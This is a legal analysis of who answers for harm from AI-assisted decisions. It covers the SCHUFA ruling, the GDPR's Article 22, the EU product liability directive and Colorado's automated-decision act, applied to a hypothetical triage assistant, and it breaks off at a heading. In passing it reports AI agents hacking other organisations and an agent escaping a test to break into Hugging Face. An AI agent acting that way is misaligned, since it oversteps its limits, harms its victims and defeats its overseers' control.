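Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied *SCHUFA* within two weeks, on 21 December 2023. The public employment service had planned to use a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, which would influence the help they received. A lower court had accepted the plan because advisers would have the last word. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside because an adviser's formal power to depart from the estimate did not settle whether the estimate determined the result in practice. The judges did not have to divide duties between a supplier and its customer, since the employment service was going to run the program itself. But they confirmed that the test concerns what people do with a score as well as what they are allowed to do.

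Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It rewrote Article 22 as a list of the cases in which a controller may decide by automated means alone, rather than as a right. It also made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would mainly help lenders and other companies that deal with large numbers of consumers.

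Member states resisted part of this in the Council. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early compromise that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A later draft dated 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), rewrote the article but restored the right "not to be subject" to automated decisions and kept the Commission's point about contracts. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft by Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions.

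None of these proposals is law. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but that Parliament, whose members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, had not adopted its own. Neither the Commission's wording of Article 22 nor the May draft defines "decision", so the reasoning in *SCHUFA* would probably still apply under either.

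### What the bank still answers for

Under *SCHUFA*, a credit agency whose scores play a determining role in lending decisions needs a legal ground for producing them, must provide safeguards and has to explain the scores, but it is not liable for every refused loan. The data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the obligation falls on the agency "rather than just on the lender". The lender is still a controller and needs its own legal ground for using the data. If it rejects applicants without any human involvement, it is also subject to Article 22. Other laws, such as those on discrimination, still apply to its lending.

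People can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the GDPR, but the agency's breach may not have harmed the applicant. A bank is entitled to turn down a risky borrower, so proving that SCHUFA failed to explain its score would not prove that OQ should have got the loan. In medicine, the link between breach and harm can be closer. The man sent home with a clot could argue that a nurse would have examined him properly and kept him in if the hospital had obeyed the ban on automated decisions, but he would have to prove it. His claim would be about how the decision was made. Article 22 does not cover whether a product defect made the score wrong.

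Some of the article's safeguards are also poorly suited to suppliers. The controller must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. SCHUFA can have an employee review a score, but it cannot grant the loan. A model developer's staff could do even less for a patient in an emergency department, since they would be reviewing the case remotely after he had gone home, probably from another country.

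### Why the reasoning might reach a model developer

The argument for extending *SCHUFA* to foundation models starts from similar facts. A language model scores the urgency of a patient's symptoms, and a nurse adopts the score and sends the patient home. If nurses adopt nearly all the scores, the model's output has determined the outcome much as SCHUFA's credit score did, and the hospital's formal responsibility for triage looks like the bank's formal responsibility for lending.

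The argument also depends on who can explain the score. The hospital cannot say why the model gave the man a low one. The software firm that built the assistant knows what instructions it wrote, but not what the model learned in training or why that led it to discount a swollen calf. If anyone can explain this, the developer can. On the Court's reasoning, letting the developer argue that it merely supplied an input would recreate the gap, because the company with the duty would again lack the information.

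*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* weakens that second point. If an explanation can consist of showing how different facts would have changed the result, anyone able to run the model can produce one. The software firm could resubmit the man's details without the swollen calf, or with a stronger description of his breathing, and compare the scores. Because a language model's answers can vary, the firm would have to repeat each test many times, but it would not need the model's parameters or the developer's training data.

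Asking the model to justify its own score would be much less useful, because a fluent justification may not reflect how the model produced the score. CK had already received an explanation of her score that did not match the decision.

If the developer has since replaced the hosted version that scored the man, the software firm can no longer repeat the test without the developer's help, since only the developer might still have a copy. That is a good reason to require developers to keep old versions, or at least to make them available when a patient asks for an explanation, but it is a weaker reason to say that the developer decided to send the man home.

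### Why the comparison breaks down

SCHUFA designed its score to predict only whether a person would pay, and sold it to businesses that wanted to know. A foundation model has no comparable purpose. It produces an urgency score only because the software firm asked for one. The firm also chose the scale, decided which symptoms the nurse must enter and set the level below which the screen suggests discharge, so it is the company in the chain that most resembles SCHUFA.

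The two companies also differ in their position under data protection law. SCHUFA was a controller. It kept its own files on OQ and decided for itself to turn them into a score. A developer that sells access to a model usually receives the patient's details only briefly, as a processor working under the instructions of the software firm or the hospital. Article 22 puts its duties on controllers. A processor that starts deciding for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use, so a developer that kept the symptom data to train its next model could take on new duties for that training, but they would not make it responsible for the triage score.

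This difference removes much of the gap that worried the Court. SCHUFA owed the bank's customers no explanation unless it was itself taking decisions, but a processor must help its controller respond when people exercise their rights, and must pass equivalent obligations to any further processor it brings in. If the patient asks why he got a low score, the hospital has to answer, the software firm has to help, and the firm can require help from the developer. These obligations may fail in practice, especially where a small firm has signed a large developer's standard terms. But the patient can still ask the hospital for an explanation, and the law does not have to treat the developer as practising medicine.

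The Council's May draft would require processors, as well as controllers, to build data protection into their services, but it states that the controller alone remains responsible for determining the purpose and means of processing.

Even the software firm may be a processor, if it runs the assistant only for the hospital and on the hospital's instructions. Before applying *SCHUFA* to the firm, a court would then have to decide whether the ruling's reasoning covers a supplier that keeps no files of its own. The ruling mentions only scores produced by "a credit information agency". The Court of Justice's concern that companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them would support a wider reading, but the processor's duty to assist would favor a narrower one, since the patient already has a route to the information.

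Industry has focused on a different problem, which is that the ruling moves responsibility from the business that makes the final choice to a supplier that may not know how its output is used. *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024) makes this criticism. It comes from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank that the law firm Hunton set up and companies fund. The think tank's members include companies that would bear the extra duties, but the objection is fair. A supplier cannot reliably comply with a rule that applies only when customers use its output in certain ways internally. It might sell the same service to two banks and need a legal ground under Article 22 for only one of them.

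A credit agency can ask lenders how they use its scores, write limits into its contracts, or assume that lenders will rely heavily on the scores and comply in every case. These precautions are much more expensive for a general-purpose developer, because it has thousands of customers doing different things, most of which don't involve decisions about a person. If it assumed that every output might determine such a decision, it would have to seek a legal ground for each output, and it would rarely find one for health data.

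As under the component parts rule, the balance changes when a developer sells a model built for emergency triage and its output goes more or less directly to the nurse. If the developer also keeps its own patient records and uses them to produce the scores, it resembles SCHUFA closely enough that the ruling poses a serious legal risk. Selling the model under another company's brand would make little difference.

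### What the idea can do outside data protection

A claimant suing for negligence or a defective product cannot rely on Article 22, but might borrow the reasoning. Suppliers such as CoreLogic argue in their defence that the customer made the decision. Where the customer almost always adopts the supplier's output, that argument is a poor reason to stop examining the supplier's conduct. The supplier should still be able to show that its output was sound or that it took reasonable care. A supplier whose output plays a determining role loses one defence, but the claimant must still prove everything else.

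When a model runs inside another firm's product, a court would have to apply the test twice, because someone else may have determined the output that determined the discharge. In Variant B, the score determines what happens to the man, but the software firm's instruction to keep referrals down determines the score. Only in Variant A does the inquiry lead back to the developer, because there the model misses the sign whatever its instructions. A court that looked only at the final output would treat the two cases alike and hold the developer liable for an instruction the software firm wrote.

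### How often people follow a recommendation

The test depends on reliance, and experiments suggest that people who are free to reject an AI recommendation often accept it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. Names and group memberships signalled the candidates' race. Some participants chose unaided, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI set either to treat the candidates alike or to prefer one race. Participants who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of every race at equal rates. When the AI preferred one race, participants also preferred it in up to 90% of cases.

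The 90% figure is the top of the range and comes from cases where the AI was severely biased. The applications were invented, so nobody had to work with the person they picked. But the participants had full control over each choice and still mostly reproduced the AI's bias. An employer whose staff did the same could truthfully say that a human had made every decision.

Doctors are better placed than volunteers to notice a bad suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed at least 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, saw only sound suggestions. The others saw suggestions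 with planted errors in three of the six cases.

The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if the doctors did equally well on the rest. The study was small, used written cases, and measured the quality of the doctors' reasoning, not how often they copied a mistake. Still, the result makes it hard to treat training and a right to disagree as proof of independent judgment.

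These findings favour the CJEU's approach over the Second Circuit's on one point. A customer's legal power to overrule a supplier is weak evidence of what happened, so the court should look at what the customer did. The findings do not show that the supplier should answer for the result, because reliance also depends on the layout of the screen, the time allowed for each case and what managers say to staff who disagree. The model's developer controls none of these.

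### Two hospitals and one assistant

To apply the test to Variant C, suppose two EU hospitals use the same assistant, built on the same model. Nurses at the first hospital adopt 98 of every 100 scores, while nurses at the second change 30 of every 100.

Agreement rates alone do not show how often nurses defer to the assistant, even though the first hospital looks like the banks in *SCHUFA* and nurses at the second seem to think for themselves. If the assistant is good, competent nurses will often reach the same answer without it. If nurses at the first hospital, working alone, would have chosen the same level as the assistant for 95 patients in 100, they gave way to it in three of the other five cases. If nurses at the second hospital, working alone, would have matched it for 60 patients in 100, they gave way in 10 of the other 40.

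On these figures, the first hospital relies on the score more, since its nurses defer to it in 60% of disagreements, compared with 25% at the second. The difference is much smaller than in the headline numbers, and a different assumption about what nurses would have decided without the score could reverse it. The only way to know is to record the nurse's own view before the score appears.

Which scores the nurses change also matters. The finding in *SCHUFA* was that a low score almost always led to refusal, and it did not depend on how banks treated applicants with good scores. Likewise, for a patient who was sent home, the relevant question is what happens to people with low urgency scores. Suppose the assistant at the second hospital rates 60 patients as urgent and 40 as not urgent, and all 30 of the nurses' changes are downgrades. The nurses often overrule the assistant, yet every patient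 it scores low is sent home. For the man with the clot, the score would be just as decisive as at a hospital where the nurses never disagreed with the assistant.

If the score does play a determining role, Article 22 would require either the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, because the hospital is using health data. A man struggling for breath cannot meaningfully consent to automated triage, and Article 22 does not accept the GDPR's ordinary ground for processing data to provide medical care. Unless national law specifically authorises this kind of triage, the hospital's best course is to give the nurses time for a genuine review.

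Responsibility falls next on the software firm, because it designed the score for this use. Article 22 may bind the firm directly, depending on whether it is a controller or a processor, but in either role it should be able to show which symptoms determined a score.

The developer supplied the same model to both hospitals and could not have learned from its logs which nurses were exercising judgment. Giving it a different legal status at each hospital would therefore not help it decide how to behave. It could sensibly owe the software firm an accurate account of the model's known weaknesses and a way to test the version that scored the man, and those duties would be the same at both hospitals.

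## How do the new statutes divide responsibility?

Two recent laws address how suppliers of AI and their customers share responsibility. The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to cover software, including software that one company builds into another's product. Colorado has passed an act on automated decisions that makes developers possible defendants in discrimination cases and divides the blame between them and their customers. The laws overlap very little because the EU rules mainly compensate physical injury, while Colorado's concern opportunities such as jobs and loans. They also have opposite rules for cases where one of the responsible companies cannot pay.

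### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on defective products and keeps manufacturers strictly liable to people harmed by them. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products that reached the market on that day covered by neither directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

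The directive's new definition of a product includes software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The preamble also covers software that customers use over the internet. A hosted model might instead count as a "related service", a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, but the directive also treats these as components. European courts can therefore avoid the American argument about whether a model is a product or a service.

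A developer can still argue that the directive does not apply. The preamble excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a developer might say that an urgency score is information. That argument looks weak, because the patient would be complaining about how the software calculated the score. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model for anyone to use could probably rely on this exclusion, but a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services would find that harder.

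### The developer as a component maker

In the triage example, the software firm is the manufacturer of the assistant. It is liable for defects in any component it built in, so the man with the clot can claim against it without finding out whether the low score came from the firm's instructions or from the model. He can also claim against the model's developer, as a component manufacturer, if a defect in the model made the assistant defective.

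A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable uses, how the manufacturer presented it and the foreseeable effect of other products that customers will probably combine with it. This gives foreseeability more weight than the U.S. Supreme Court did in *DeVries*, but it does not make a developer responsible for every use it can imagine. The developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect specialist triage from a general-purpose model, but having hospitals on its customer list would undermine that argument.

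A product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. The man could use the differences between chatbots on high-risk respiratory cases as evidence, but he would need something more, such as a known fault that the developer had not fixed.

As a component maker, the developer has a defence if it proves that the assistant's defect is attributable to the assistant's design or to instructions the software firm gave the developer. The instruction to keep referrals down is part of the assistant's design. The defence would also cover a developer that had trained a model exactly as the firm specified. That developer's position is similar to that of the fabricator that built a tank to order in *Zaza*.

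The man has to show a defect in the model, as a claimant who blames a defective component must under section 5 of the American *Restatement*, though the directive's evidence rules give him some help. But the developer has to prove that the fault lay in the assistant's design. If a court has found the model defective, a developer that cannot explain why its model produced the score is therefore worse off in Europe than in the United States.

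The European rule favors developers on another point, because it contains no equivalent of substantial participation. If one of the developer's engineers helped write the dangerous instruction, an American court could hold the developer liable even though its model was sound. In Europe, the man would have to argue that the developer became a manufacturer of the assistant by helping to develop it, or sue for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place. The first argument is plausible if the engineer drafted the referral rules, but the directive does not define how much help makes a supplier the manufacturer of the whole product.

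### Updates and later discoveries

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The European Union does not allow this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the software remained within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer that hosts its model is therefore responsible for any fault it introduces in a new version, and it may be responsible for failing to fix an old fault.

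A developer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. For a product still within the manufacturer's control, the relevant knowledge includes what people learned after the sale. If researchers in 2028 published a reliable way to find the model's blind spot, a developer still running the model could not rely on the state of knowledge in 2027. The directive lets member states withdraw this defence in some circumstances, so the outcome may differ between countries.

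If a model developer is based outside the EU, as many are, the injured person can claim against whoever imported the product or component, or against a representative the developer has authorised in writing to act for it. The developer remains liable too.

### Which harms count

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Compensation covers the financial losses that result from these harms, so the man with the clot could recover the wages he lost while in hospital.

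A refused job or loan is not on the list. An applicant rejected by a defective hiring tool may lose more in wages than the man did, but has no claim under the directive unless the rejection led to one of the listed harms. National law on discrimination or negligence may still help the applicant. The directive also doesn't cover the insurer that paid out on forged medical letters in Variant E, both because it is a company and because its loss was purely financial.

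The limit will matter more as people let AI agents handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's 13 October warning that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. Under the directive, a company that sells a defective agent under its own brand is liable if the agent destroys a customer's family photographs, but not if it empties the customer's bank account.

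### Several companies, one claim

When two or more companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, and national law governs how the one that pays can recover from the others. A manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the victim because someone else's mistake contributed to the damage. If the assistant was defective and the nurse was careless too, the software firm still owes the man full compensation, though his own carelessness could reduce it.

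Contracts cannot take away the victim's claim, so a clause in the developer's terms that excludes liability for medical use has no effect against a patient. The clause may still matter between the developer and the software firm. The directive has one special rule on this, under which the manufacturer of a finished product is bound by its agreement not to seek reimbursement from a component maker that was a small business when it put its software on the market.

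The rule seems designed for a small software house that supplies a large manufacturer, but with foundation models a large developer usually supplies a small integrator. The directive offers the triage firm no comparable protection. If the firm has signed away its right to reimbursement in the developer's standard terms, national contract law will determine whether it can recover anything. A&O Shearman's warning about application developers in a "squeezed middle" therefore still applies, and strict liability worsens their position.

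### The state of national laws

A directive sets goals that EU countries must write into their own laws, in this case by 9 December 2026. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), would be the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reports that parliament held the bill's first reading on 4 March and that the government planned for the law to take effect on 9 December. In June the bill was still going through parliament, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026).

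Residents of a country that misses the deadline will be in a weaker legal position for a while. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with a directive as far as they can, but one private party generally cannot sue another under the directive itself. The 1985 rules will also still apply to products already on the market. If a model changes every few weeks, courts may have to decide which versions are new products and which are updates to old ones.

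### What the AI Act makes developers tell their customers

Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's separate regulation of AI safety, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare and update documentation for firms that intend to build AI systems on the model. The documentation must help those firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties under the Act. Developers may protect trade secrets, and some open-source models are exempt.

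The Act lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, its acceptable use policy, the technical means of integrating it and information about its training data. The Act's list does not include error rates in particular uses, so a software firm could receive everything on it and still not learn that the model tends to miss blood clots. However, a developer that knew of the weakness and left it out would have trouble showing that it had explained the model's limitations. The developer owes this duty to integrators, so the hospital has to rely on what the software firm passes on.

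The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine developers. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which AI agents had hacked other organisations. As with other regulatory duties, a breach does not in itself entitle injured people to damages. If the developer never told the software firm about the blood clots, the Commission could penalise that failure without deciding whether a proper document would have kept the man in hospital. A court would have to decide that before awarding damages. Some breaches, such as an incomplete description of training data, also have nothing to do with any injury.

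A breach can still support a claim under another law. Courts must consider safety requirements when they decide whether a product was defective, and in some cases a breach of those requirements lets the claimant rely on a presumption that it was. National law may also allow claims. German law, for example, allows damages when someone breaks a statute meant to protect the injured person. However, it's uncertain whether courts would see Article 53 as protecting patients, since its immediate purpose is to inform businesses.

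In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have linked regulatory duties more closely to compensation. It would have let courts presume in certain cases that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to Stanciuc, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in a European Parliament debate in October 2026, and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable.

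The new product liability directive already covers a defective AI product that injures somebody at home, so the charger is not the best example of a gap. The directive does not cover lost money, discrimination, or harm from a model that its developer has neither sold nor put into service. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a company and the agent was not yet a product on the market. Van Sparrentak's proposal for a new act covering testing and development would address this gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with the Socialist member Brando Benifei among others, also discusses harm during testing and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain.

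### Colorado's act and its developers

Colorado's broad 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care, but it never took effect. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, replaces it with a narrower act that applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November, although Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado rewrites its AI law* mentions that litigation could affect the timetable.

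The act covers automated decision-making technology, meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or recommendation, that people use in making a decision about an individual. It applies when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services.

A company can become a "developer" by making or selling such a technology, by developing a component "designed, marketed, intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted" to be part of one, or by altering another technology so that it becomes one. The definition clearly covers a model that its developer advertises to makers of hiring software. Of its exceptions, the most important for general-purpose models is that a company is not a developer if someone integrated its component into a decision-making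 tool without the company's actual knowledge.

"Actual knowledge" is a standard generous to developers. In *Webb*, the asbestos case, a court could consider what a supplier should have known about its customer. Under Colorado's exception, a developer that could have learned from its logs that a firm was screening job applicants, but never looked, would not have actual knowledge. Even a developer that knows may not be covered, because the definition includes a component maker only if it intended, marketed, documented or supplied the component for decision-making tools. A developer that forbids hiring uses and then discovers one could argue that it remains outside the act. The claimant might reply that a hosted model is itself the decision-making technology, not a component of it, and so falls under a different part of the definition.

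A separate exception covers general chat tools, but only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the tool for consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy forbids using its output in such decisions. The text refers to configuration "by a person", which seems broad enough to include a customer. Once a software firm has configured a chat model to score applicants, the exception does not cover the finished tool, even if the model developer's policy forbids that use.

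Developers covered by the act must tell deployers about intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and how to monitor the technology and have people review its decisions. They must also tell deployers about material updates, including changes to a model's parameters or default settings that will probably affect its performance in its intended use. Public release notes are enough only if the developer also alerts each deployer directly. These duties apply only where the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for such decisions.

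The act does not explain how this works when an integrator stands between the developer and the deployer, but the attorney general's August 2026 draft rules would. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, the rules would require a "midstream developer", which builds another company's covered technology into its own, to obtain the upstream documentation and make it available to the next company. The sophisticated intermediary doctrine lets suppliers rely on intermediaries to play a similar role, but does not require intermediaries to play it.

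Only the attorney general can enforce the information duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless they knew of it or had repeatedly broken the act. An applicant who never received a required notice cannot sue over the omission.

### What "materially influence" means

In Colorado, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. This threshold is much lower than the "determining role" in *SCHUFA*. A credit score that counted for a fifth of a lender's assessment could materially influence the result in Colorado without determining it in the EU sense. Colorado's consequences are also lighter, since it requires notices, explanations and a chance of human review, while Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits the decision unless an exception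 applies.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two ways to identify a trivial factor. One would limit the term to factors with only a trifling or incidental effect, and the other would include any factor that was not substantial. Both would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, and the decision agreed with it.

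Suppose a recruiter sees that software has scored an applicant 35 out of 100, reads the application and rejects the applicant. The presumption applies under either proposal. Under the narrower meaning of "trivial", the employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter had recorded her own view before she saw the score. Under the wider meaning, it could be enough to show that she had studied and understood other substantial information that supported the rejection, and had authority to decide differently.

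Byte Back expects the wider meaning to make it easier for companies to escape the act. That meaning would also fit poorly with the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which suggests that asking whether a recruiter had the power to disagree will often miss the software's influence, and that a record of her earlier opinion would reveal at least some of it.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) urged the department in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to narrow the presumption and to delay the new obligations until at least twelve months after the final rules. The department had so far offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". It must adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027.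 It may also define material influence, but the act does not require it to.

The department also asked who should meet a deployer's obligations when an outside vendor runs the technology, such as a staffing agency whose results an employer relies on. The statute does not specify who should. American judges faced a similar question in cases involving Workday and CoreLogic.

### Relative fault, intended use and void indemnities

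The act's rules on compensation apply only to lawsuits under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. A developer or deployer may be liable in these lawsuits if a covered technology materially influenced the decision. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the 2024 act had no comparable provision. Derek Mobley had to argue that Workday was the employers' agent in order to sue it under federal law, but an applicant in Colorado can cite a statute that explicitly mentions developers.

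It is less certain how much this provision adds, because the act also states that it creates no new private right to sue. A developer could argue that the provision only divides blame among companies covered by existing discrimination law, and that this law covers employers rather than developers. That argument is weak because there would be little reason to write rules on a developer's share of the blame if applicants could never sue one, but a court will have to settle the question.

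When a developer and a deployer are both responsible, the court divides liability between them according to their relative fault. The Colorado act creates no joint and several liability beyond what state law already permits. An employer cannot avoid liability by blaming the software, because using such technology is no defence to discrimination.

A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the technology in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these is enough, which limits how far a developer can protect itself through its contract. If the contract bans using the model for hiring but the developer's sales staff have shown employers how to rank applicants with it, the developer marketed that use. A developer that did none of these things is not liable under the act for the customer's use, even if that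 use was easy to foresee. The European Union chose the broader test of reasonably foreseeable use.

The act also voids contract terms that make one company cover another's liability for the other company's own discriminatory acts. An employer's promise to reimburse a vendor for any discrimination claim would therefore be void to the extent that the vendor caused the discrimination. A developer may still enforce such a promise if the employer used the technology outside its intended purpose and the developer had met its documentation duties. Companies may still buy insurance.

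The ban clearly covers contracts between a developer and a deployer. It is less clear whether it covers a model developer's contract with a software firm that builds on its model, since the act may classify both as developers. The ban also covers any contract "for the use of" the technology in making a consequential decision, and a court could read that to include a supply agreement for a hiring tool. If the court did not, a large model developer could still use its standard terms to pass its share of the blame to a small software firm.

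### One loss under both rules

Suppose a victim loses €1,000,000, and a court finds the model developer 20% responsible and the software firm 80%. The firm has only €100,000.

Under proportionate liability, the developer pays its €200,000 share. The firm owes €800,000 but can pay only €100,000, so the victim receives €300,000 and bears the remaining €700,000 loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole €1,000,000 from the developer. The developer is then entitled to €800,000 from the firm but gets only €100,000, so it ends up paying €900,000, four and a half times its share.

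The outcomes differ only because the firm cannot pay €700,000. If the firm had enough insurance to cover its share, the victim would be paid in full and the developer would ultimately pay €200,000 under either rule. Under joint liability, though, the developer might first have to pay the victim more than that and then recover the excess from the insurer.

The rules also change what companies will dispute. If the court put the developer's responsibility at 5%, the amount it owes would fall to €50,000 under proportionate liability but stay at €900,000 under joint liability, where only a finding of no liability would reduce it. European developers are therefore likely to contest whether the model was defective, while those in Colorado have reason to argue over their exact share of responsibility.

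I would not call the European result unfair when the model was defective, because an innocent victim has a stronger claim to protection than a company that contributed to the harm. The result is harsher on a developer that contributed little while an undercapitalised firm made most of the decisions. In that case, Colorado protects the developer at the victim's expense.

### Variants A, B and C

The man with the clot could use the EU rules but would gain almost nothing from Colorado's act. Its rules on shared fault do not apply because his claim is for an injury, not discrimination. He would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, which the act leaves intact. The act also exempts most health providers, and the contractors that handle patient data for them, from its information duties, except in employment decisions. It also exempts medical devices that the U.S. Food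 and Drug Administration oversees. A Colorado hospital must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

The exemption does not list the section on discrimination claims, so a patient might still use that section against the hospital or its suppliers if the assistant scored patients of one race as less urgent than equally ill patients of another. The drafting is awkward because the exemption removes the section that defines "developer" and "deployer".

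To compare the two laws on similar facts, suppose a software firm uses the same model to score job applicants in Colorado. In case A, the model marks down older applicants in every product that uses it. In case B, the model is sound, but the software firm instructs it to prefer recent graduates. In case C, the employer's recruiters follow nearly every score without checking it.

| Variant | The triage patient under the EU directive | The job applicant under Colorado's act |
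|---|---|---|
| A: the fault is in the model | The developer and the software firm are each liable for the whole loss, if the model was defective | The developer owes its share, if it supplied the model for hiring and knew of the integration |
| B: the fault is in the integrator's instruction | The software firm is liable; the developer can rely on its component maker's defence | The software firm bears most or all of the suppliers' share |
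| C: staff follow the score | The hospital may be liable under national law, and the software firm too if its design encouraged blind reliance | The employer bears a large share; a supplier pays only for its own part in the discrimination |

The job applicant has no claim under the EU directive in any of the three variants, because a lost job is not a harm the directive covers.

In Variant A, the developer can be responsible under both laws, but the tests differ. Under the directive, liability depends on how safe the model was. A developer that knew nothing about triage could still be liable if hospital use was reasonably foreseeable and the model was not safe enough. Under Colorado's law, liability also depends on what the developer intended the model to do and what it knew, so a developer with no involvement in hiring could avoid liability for the same bias.

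In Europe, the outcome in Variant C depends on the product's design. A wrong score does not prove a defect, since people may not be entitled to expect a tool that never errs, and a hospital that ignored clear instructions might be the only one at fault. But the assistant could be defective if the firm could foresee that hurried nurses would follow the score and the screen made that more likely. The nurse's mistake would then not reduce what the firm owes the man. In either place, the model developer would normally owe nothing unless the wrong score came from a fault in the model.

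## What if the customer alters the model, or someone misuses it?

In two variants of the triage example, the model behaves acceptably when its developer supplies it. In Variant D, the software firm's retraining removes the model's caution. In Variant E, a fraudster uses the finished assistant to forge medical letters, and an insurer pays out on them. In both, the developer will argue that someone else's later choice caused the loss.

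### When a later choice ends earlier responsibility

American courts call a later act a "superseding cause" when it ends the responsibility of someone whose earlier carelessness also contributed to the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline from a derailed tank car ran into a street, where a man named Duerr struck a match, and the explosion injured a bystander. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if Duerr had only been lighting a cigar, since somebody was likely to do that. If he had meant to start a fire, his crime would be a superseding cause and the railroad would not be liable.

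Courts now give less weight to whether the later act was a crime. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone else's later act does not excuse the first party if the likelihood of that act is part of what made the first party careless. For example, a burglary does not excuse a house-sitter who left the front door open, because the risk of burglary is one reason to close it.

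Foreseeability therefore matters both to whether the developer was careless and to whether the later act excuses it. Any developer can foresee that somebody will use its model for fraud, but so can a company that sells word processors, and selling a useful tool with that general knowledge is not careless. If a developer ignored repeated reports that a customer was forging medical letters, however, further forgeries would be the danger it should have guarded against, and the customer's guilt would not excuse it. German law gives similar weight to notice. In a 2013 judgment on Google's autocomplete feature, which Hacker and Holweg discuss, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that suggested search terms were violating someone's rights.

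A developer might also argue that the model itself was the later actor. A 2025 California statute, cited by Ramakrishnan, bars defendants from pleading that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

Two cases about altered products from New York's highest court bear on retraining. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for the design because the machine was safe when it left the manufacturer, even though there was evidence that the manufacturer knew what the factory would do. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder that then injured a teenage employee. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard even when it is not liable for the design.

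Other courts expect more from a product's design. An Ohio court held in 1995 that a product can be defective if it isn't designed to prevent a foreseeable misuse. A developer could therefore face a claim that its model's safeguards were too easy to remove, as well as a claim that it should have warned customers.

### Who becomes the provider of an altered model?

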